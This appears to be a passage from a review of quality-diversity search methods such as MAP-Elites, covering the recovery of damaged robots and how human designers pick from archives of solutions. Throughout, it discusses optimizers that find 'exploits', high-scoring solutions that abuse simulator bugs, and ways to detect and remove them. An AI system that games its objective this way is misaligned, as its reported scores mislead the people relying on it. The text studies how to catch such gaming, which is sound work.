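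After one more failed slide, the robot tries the slower gait. If that gait scores 0.3, as it did in simulation, every other prediction is lower and the search stops. The robot has found a gait that works without the exploit in three trials, but it never tries its best walking gait. An archive therefore protects a robot best when it has good gaits that don't rely on exploits and are far from them, not just next to them.

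Under bug B, there are no honest gaits to fall back on. At best, the robot finds an exploit that also walks without the bug's help. Adding the force axis keeps 25 honest gaits in the archive, but a failed trial of an exploit can still make them look useless. The bug adds 10 to the recorded speed, so the failed trial produces an error of about −10. This lowers the predicted speed of a gait with a correlation of only 0.06 to the failed one by 0.6, more than the full speed of the best honest walker. Designers can avoid this by deleting entries with impossible speeds before the robot leaves the laboratory.

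### Several ways to reach the same place

Intelligent Trial and Error finds one gait for walking in one direction, and between trials someone may have to put the robot back at its starting point. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) lets a damaged robot learn while it travels. The archive holds about 1,500 three-second movements, sorted by where the robot ends up. After each movement, Gaussian processes correct the predicted destinations of similar movements. A planner then chooses the next movement, accounting for obstacles and the uncertainty of the predictions.

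Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues removed the right middle leg of a real hexapod and sent it to a series of targets about 2.8 metres apart. In an arena without a central obstacle, the robot needed a median of 13 movements per target with learning and 28 without. With the obstacle, the medians were 18 and 25. Without learning, the robot tended to get stuck against the obstacle. They say that learning helped more on the real robot than in simulation because learning had to correct the simulator's errors as well as compensate for the missing leg.

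This archive has only one movement for each destination. If that movement is an exploit or relies on a broken leg, the planner has to take a different route. In *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity*, Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022) gave the robot several ways to make the same movement by building the repertoire in three layers. The bottom layer holds one-second movements of a single leg. The middle layer combines six of them into a one-second walk, and the top layer chains three walks together. The middle layer also sorts walks by which legs carry the robot, with 64 possible combinations. After damage, the robot can keep the planned destination and learn which combination of legs still gets it there.

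Their real hexapod, also missing its right middle leg, had to get through a maze. Each method had 16 runs, four with each of four separately built repertoires.

| Method | Median movements to leave the maze |
| --- | --- |
| Three layers, legs chosen by trial and error | 26 |
| Three layers, legs chosen at random | 32 |
| Reset-free method, destinations and leg use as axes | 46 |
| Reset-free method, destinations only | 53 |

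The difference between the first two rows may be due to chance. Chance also affected how useful each repertoire was. With destinations as the only axes, the robot solved the maze in a median of 28 movements using one repertoire, but needed more than 50 with each of the other three. Allard and colleagues explain that some repertoires happen to contain many movements that don't need the damaged leg. Archives can likewise vary by chance in how many of their entries avoid a simulator bug, unless one of the axes is related to the bug.

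### Measuring the real robot

A real trial exposes an exploit only if the measurement is sound. Cully and colleagues discarded the camera's impossible readings from flipped robots. They also checked the camera by hand on 40 gaits and found that its median reading was 2.2% too low. Low readings do little harm because the robot tries another gait, but a false high reading can satisfy the 90% rule and end the search with a gait that doesn't work.

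Short trials are another weakness, because a gait may lunge forward for a second and then fall over. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, addressed this by running candidate gaits beforehand for much longer on simulated robots with various kinds of damage. A model trained on these runs predicts which gaits are likely to last. After new damage, the robot uses the model's cautious estimates to choose gaits for trials of 0.75 seconds, or 1.5 seconds if the gait looks promising.

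Kim scored gaits by the geometric mean of four numbers between 0 and 1, for speed, straightness, energy use and stability:

quality = (speed × straightness × energy × stability)^(1/4)

This makes it harder for three good scores to compensate for a very bad one. If a gait scores 1 on three measures and 0.01 on stability, its quality is 0.32, while an ordinary average would be 0.75. Kim also sets the quality to zero if the robot is unstable for more than 5% of the time.

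In 108 simulated tasks, the final gait's quality was 0.106 higher on average than with a comparison method inspired by Intelligent Trial and Error, and the share of runs that ended with a nearly useless gait was 27.8 percentage points lower. The comparison method was not a faithful copy of the original, and the robot chose from only 24 similar gaits instead of a large archive. The result therefore supports testing for endurance but doesn't show how the original method would have performed.

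### The cost of failed trials

A failed trial on the hexapod usually takes only about eight seconds, but on a staircase it might destroy the robot. Cully and colleagues compared search methods in simulation partly because running all the trials on the real robot would have repeatedly worn it out or broken it. With the arm, they worried that its parts would collide with each other, which wears out the gearboxes. The archive reduced this risk because it contained only postures in which the intact arm did not hit itself. The search without an archive started from random postures, so they had to check each one in simulation before trying it.

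The quadruped in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* built its repertoire from five hours of real-world experience. A rule kept it from learning skills in which it was not upright. After damage, it used Intelligent Trial and Error to choose among the skills it had learned. Learning without a simulator means that early failures happen on the real hardware. In simulated tests where whole legs failed, a method that learned only eight skills, all close to the best possible, did better than the one with the large repertoire.

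### Replications in Cape Town and in Python

At the University of Cape Town, Mailer, Nitschke and Raw repeated the hexapod experiment with a different robot and controller (*Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot*, 2021). They tested each of 40 archives on every way of losing one or two legs, for a total of 840 simulated tests. In the easier cases, the simulated robot adapted and walked nearly as fast as before the damage. It was slowest when two adjacent legs had failed.

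Mailer and colleagues also ran six tests on the real robot. With one or two failed legs, it walked about twice as fast as with its standard gait, which supports the original result. But it needed 9 to 12 trials even without damage, compared with two to five in the original experiment. Its feet also slipped on the laboratory's carpet. They explain that the gaits could rely on high friction for grip in the simulator. Needing many trials without damage is a useful warning sign, because only the gap between simulation and reality can make an undamaged robot's best gaits fail.

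Half of Mailer's archives had 20,000 cells and half had 40,000. The smaller archives usually led to faster gaits, because the search had spent more evaluations on each cell. With the larger ones, the robot needed fewer trials when two adjacent legs had failed. *Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot*, a 2025 study by Pouroullis, Blore and colleagues at the same university, compared five types of controller and archives of 5,000 to 40,000 cells in simulation. The best combination was a 10,000-cell archive of neural networks whose structure and connections had both evolved. The best size for other controllers ranged from 5,000 to 40,000 cells, so a larger archive does not always improve recovery.

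*Recode* reimplements the arm experiment in Python from the published description, without consulting the original code. It includes all 14 kinds of damage but uses no real arm, and its simulator lets the arm pass through itself. Its archive therefore contains high-scoring postures near the centre that a real arm could not reach. The program tests the damaged arm in the same simulator, so those postures can pass every trial.

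## Leaving the final choice to human designers

A damaged robot picks from its archive by speed, but a human designer can also apply criteria that nobody wrote into the fitness function. The search uses that function only to fill the archive. The designer then chooses from it based on appearance, cost or a feeling that something is wrong, and may notice an exploit that the evaluator rewarded.

Designers already used optimization software in a similar way before MAP-Elites existed. Bradner, Iorio and Davis (2014) interviewed 15 architects and three people in manufacturing for *Parameters Tell the Design Story*. The researchers were surprised that many of them used the computed optimum as a starting point. One group used the structurally best version of a high-rise as a first sketch for its appearance. Designers also changed the problem definition after seeing the results. Working this way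 gives designers several chances to notice an exploit, but one missed early could shape the whole design.

The same designers found the software's output hard to use. One said that even the pictures were "hard to digest for us", let alone for clients. An archive of thousands of elites needs to be summarized, and each kind of summary can hide or reveal exploits.

### Maps and coarser grids

A heat map shows two axes at a time. *T-DominO* (Gaier, Stoddart and colleagues, 2022) used three axes to sort layouts of a housing complex: the number of buildings, the open area and the length of facade per apartment. The paper copied the archive into three two-dimensional maps, one for each pair of axes, and kept the best layout in each cell. The maps showed that layouts with fewer buildings had worse ventilation unless their facades were longer.

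Dropping an axis when mapping an archive can let exploits spread if that axis had confined them. In the invented robot archive, the force axis kept bug B's exploits out of half the cells. On a map of foot contact alone, solutions from both halves compete for the same cells, and exploits win every one. A map of right-foot contact against force has ten cells, and five of them show gaits without exploits.

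Coarser grids have the same effect. *Preference-Learning Emitters for Mixed-Initiative Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros, 2022) used a 10-by-10 grid for human users, where earlier work had used 32 by 32, and split a cell into four once it held five solutions. Suppose someone displays the 25-cell archive as four large cells, grouped by whether each foot is down at least half the time. Under bug A, the slide then represents nine of the original cells, including the one with the best honest walker, so the display doesn't show that walker even though the full archive still contains it.

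### Prototypes

Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2018), in *Prototype Discovery using Quality-Diversity*, show the designer one example of each kind of solution. Their program uses SAIL to fill an archive, then places the elites on a flat map where designs with similar parameters lie close together, and groups them into classes. The prototype of each class is the member closest to all the others, because an average of the members might not be a valid design.

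In tests on wing profiles, the method found an average of ten classes. For a car's side mirror with 51 parameters, it produced about 19 prototypes per round, few enough for an engineer to look at each one.

If exploits form their own class, a designer can spot them all by looking at the class's prototype. But a few exploits in a large class of legitimate solutions would stay hidden, because the prototype is a typical member. Hagg and colleagues mention showing the fittest member instead, which would make designers more likely to see a high-scoring exploit.

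### Design rules

Designers can also draw general advice from an archive. In *Diversity-based Design Assist for Large Legged Robots*, Howard, Lowe and Geles (2020) wanted to improve MAX, a walking robot over two metres tall that weighs about 60 kilograms. They ran MAP-Elites on six features with 15,625 possible combinations, and fitness rewarded robots that used little energy relative to their weight and the distance they walked. They then took the best tenth of the designs from 20 runs and looked for linear relationships between the features.

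Two rules had an average error below 20%. The more accurate one, with an error of 9%, predicts leg length. Its two main terms are

leg length ≈ 2.27 m − 47.1 × (wall thickness − average) − 0.034 × (legs per side − average)

Legs are therefore 4.7 centimetres shorter for each extra millimetre of tube wall, and 3.4 centimetres shorter for each extra leg per side. An engineer can use these rules without opening the archive. But the rules come from the highest-scoring designs, so any exploits among those designs will affect them. Someone has to remove the exploits before the analysis, because they can't be seen in a formula.

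### Ranking by many criteria

Architects care about many objectives at once, and a design that excels at one while failing the others is rarely useful. T-DominO, the ranking method of Gaier and colleagues, favours balanced designs. It compares each design with a set of reference points, which are the scores of present and past elites from the same and nearby cells. If nᵢ is the number of reference points that the design equals or beats on objective i, then

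T-DominO score = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

When two designs fall in the same cell, the archive keeps the one with the higher score, so a user sees one design per cell. On a test problem with five objectives, 99% of the designs in the archive scored above the lowest quarter of the range on every objective, compared with 25% of the designs from a standard multi-objective optimizer.

This ranking limits how much an exploit can gain from a single faulty objective. Suppose there are three objectives and ten reference points. A design that equals or beats six of the points on each objective scores 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. An exploit with an impossible speed beats all ten points on speed, but if it comes last on the other two objectives, it scores only 10 × 1 × 1 = 10. An even higher speed would not raise its score. But if the exploit is as good as the first design on the other two objectives, it scores 10 × 6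 × 6 = 360 and wins the cell.

### What the next search learns from a choice

A designer's choice can also steer the search. In the prototype method, the members of the chosen class become the starting solutions for the next round. The resulting designs were closer to the chosen prototype than those of an unguided search and performed about as well. Some still drifted into other classes because the fitness function had not changed.

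Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2019), in *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity*, therefore added a penalty for drifting. The user divides the archive into chosen and rejected solutions. A model learns where each lies on the flat map of parameters and predicts where a new candidate would fall:

drift = distance to nearest chosen / (distance to nearest chosen + distance to nearest rejected)

adjusted fitness = fitness × (1 − w × drift)

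where w sets the strength of the penalty. Drift is 0 at a chosen solution and 1 at a rejected one.

If a user rejects bug A's slide and w is 1, another slide with a speed of 0.9 and a drift of 0.8 scores 0.18, while an honest gait with a speed of 0.3 and a drift of 0.1 scores 0.27 and takes the cell. Under bug B, an exploit that scores 10.5 would still score 2.1 after the same penalty, more than any honest gait. A larger w would fix this, but the model uses only the parameters of the solutions the user rejected. If a tiny change to an honest gait triggers the bug, the exploit and the honest gait lie at almost the same point on the map and receive almost the same penalty.

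The preference-learning emitters of Gallotta and colleagues learn which cells a player prefers. An emitter is the part of the algorithm that decides which cells supply parents. Their program creates spaceships for the game *Space Engineers*. The player picks a ship, the program breeds from it, and the emitter then picks parents for several more rounds so that the player has fewer choices to make. The simplest version counts how often the player has chosen each cell. A version with a neural network can also estimate preferences for new cells from properties such as a ship's proportions. The emitter picks a cell with predicted preference L with probability proportional to exp(L/τ), where a smaller τ makes it follow the predictions more strictly. With τ = 0.5, it picks a cell with a preference of 2 about seven times as often as one with a preference of 1.

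The emitter changes only the choice of parents. If a player never picks an exploit, the exploit will breed less often, but it will keep its cell as long as it has the highest fitness. The drift penalty can remove the exploit because it changes the score that decides which solution keeps the cell. Both methods treat a player's choice as a preference, whereas the similarity judgments that define axes are not preferences. Neither method learns the reason for the choice.

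### Simulated users

Hagg and colleagues tested their penalty with a fixed rule in place of human designers. Their maze had three exits from an inner ring, and the rule selected the paths that used one of them. The paths came either from a list of seven points or from a neural network driving a robot. The table shows the median share of solutions that took the correct or the wrong exit after the next search.

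| Use of the choice | Points, right exit | Points, wrong exit | Network, right exit | Network, wrong exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33% | 66% | 33% | 66% |
| Start from chosen solutions | 65% | 18% | 44% | 52% |
| Drift penalty | 58% | 39% | 60% | 39% |
| Both | 72% | 7% | 60% | 36% |

Results were worse for the network because a small change to its weights can send the robot through a different exit, so similar parameters do not guarantee similar behaviour. The best penalty weight was 10 for the points and 200 for the network.

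*Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* used 12 artificial users to choose apartment layouts. Four of the users changed their criterion after five selections. All the criteria matched the two axes of the archive, because the method works best when they do. These tests show that a program can follow a preference it can represent, but a real designer's preference might be less clear or steady, or might concern something that neither axis measures.

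### Real users

Gallotta and his co-authors first compared versions of their emitter by their own judgment and preferred a neural network. They then asked *Space Engineers* players to each try four versions of the system, for six rounds per version: one without automatic rounds, one that picked random parents, one that repeated the player's last choice, and one that used the neural network. Players then ranked their favourite ship from each version. Of 95 responses, 52 were usable, and the rankings did not differ significantly between versions.

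Gallotta and colleagues think the ships were too similar for the choice of emitter to matter. Several players asked for more variety, and one said the last three or four rounds were mostly useless. The archive had axes for the ships' proportions, but players still saw variations on one shape.

Designers may also use suggestions late in the design process. In *Learning the Designer's Preferences to Drive Evolution* (2020), 15 game-design students used a dungeon editor that suggested rooms generated by Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites. They created 105 rooms and applied suggestions 43 times, usually after making most of the dungeon by hand.

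The largest study, *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces* (Walton, Evans and colleagues, 2024), asked people to design a simple two-dimensional car that would travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. It analysed 808 sessions with an online tool. Users could edit cars themselves or open galleries of suggestions. Three galleries came from MAP-Elites archives, and a fourth showed random picks from all the cars tested so far. Improvement here means the gain from the best car in the first generation to the best in the session.

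| What users did | Share of sessions | Average improvement | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only watched | 50% | 124% | 7 minutes |
| Used only the editor | 36% | 243% | 12 minutes |
| Used the editor and the galleries | 14% | 420% | 28 minutes |

The difference in improvement between the last two groups was not statistically significant. Among the people who edited or selected designs, those who at least looked at a gallery did better than those who did not, but they also spent more than twice as long on the task. The galleries may have kept them interested, or more motivated people may have explored more of the tool.

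A laboratory study with 12 engineering students compared a gallery of MAP-Elites suggestions with a gallery of random ones, without telling the students which was which. All nine students who used suggestions took more from the MAP-Elites gallery, but only four of the 12 thought it was better overall. Five preferred the random gallery and three had mixed opinions. Walton and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the MAP-Elites suggestions helped the design process more than random ones, and they think a mixture of the two may be best.

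The journal version of the study appeared in 2026 as *From Metrics to Meaning*. In Swansea University's *Can AI make us more creative* (2025), Walton says that participants responded best to varied galleries that included bad designs, because these helped them move beyond their first ideas. Because there were only 12 students and their opinions were so divided, this claim is plausible but not established.

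### Whether people catch exploits

None of these studies planted an exploit and counted how many people noticed it. The car study gives some reason for concern, though, because someone who picks by score will also pick a high-scoring exploit. Half of the students said that choosing suggestions took little effort, and most of these linked this to picking the highest score. Nine of the 12 trusted the tool's results.

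The car simulator could also produce impossible distances. Walton and colleagues calculated the farthest any car could travel and removed the sessions that exceeded this limit. Some of those sessions may have come from users who had altered the tool. The calculation was a more reliable check here than asking people whether a distance looked right.

Exploits that look strange are easy for people to notice and reject. One robot in the archive of Howard and colleagues stood low and moved like a pond skater, an insect that glides on water. It used little energy, but its legs were under high structural stress. The researchers say an engineer can easily discard such a design.

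Exploits that look like legitimate solutions can mislead designers just as they mislead people who judge similarity. The noise levels in the housing study came partly from a model trained on earlier simulations, so a layout that exploited an error in that model would look like any other quiet layout. Designers with experience of real prototypes can still choose badly. The builders of the evolved LEGO legs, for example, chose a replacement that could not carry the robot.

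Looking through a whole archive is also tiring. Watching all 13,000 gaits in one of Cully's hexapod archives for five seconds each would take 18 hours. The spaceship players rated their fatigue at a little over 2 out of 4 after six rounds, and the neural network did not reduce it significantly.

A user who only wants to know whether the objective is broken can look at far fewer. If a share p of the elites are visible exploits, a random sample of n contains at least one with probability

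1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Under bug A, where 16% of the gaits are slides, a random sample of 20 has a 97% chance of including at least one. If a single gait among 13,000 is an exploit, the chance is 0.15%. Sampling is therefore most likely to find exploits when they have spread widely, which is also when the user most needs to know about them.

Even if an archive is so full of exploits that it leaves the user nothing to choose, it can show that the objective is flawed. One strange optimum might be a clever discovery, but if 20 elites with very different features all depend on the same trick, the objective almost certainly rewards the trick. The user can then change the objective and search again, as Bradner's designers did when they saw from the results that they had posed the wrong problem.

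Comparing the archive with a known design can also help. Howard and colleagues marked the existing MAX robot on their map and found it close to a group of high-scoring designs, which gave them some confidence in the simulator. If the neighbours of a proven design score many times higher than it does, the user should check for an exploit before accepting the higher scores as a real improvement.

Walton's random gallery also suggests a way to recover solutions that don't exploit bugs. It drew on every car tested, including those that had never won a cell. In the example where bug B spreads through the archive, nine out of ten mutated copies no longer exploit the bug, and MAP-Elites discards them once exploits fill every cell. A gallery that sampled these discarded copies would mostly show the designer gaits that don't rely on the bug. These gaits would not be the best possible, but they could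 be starting points for a search with a repaired simulator.
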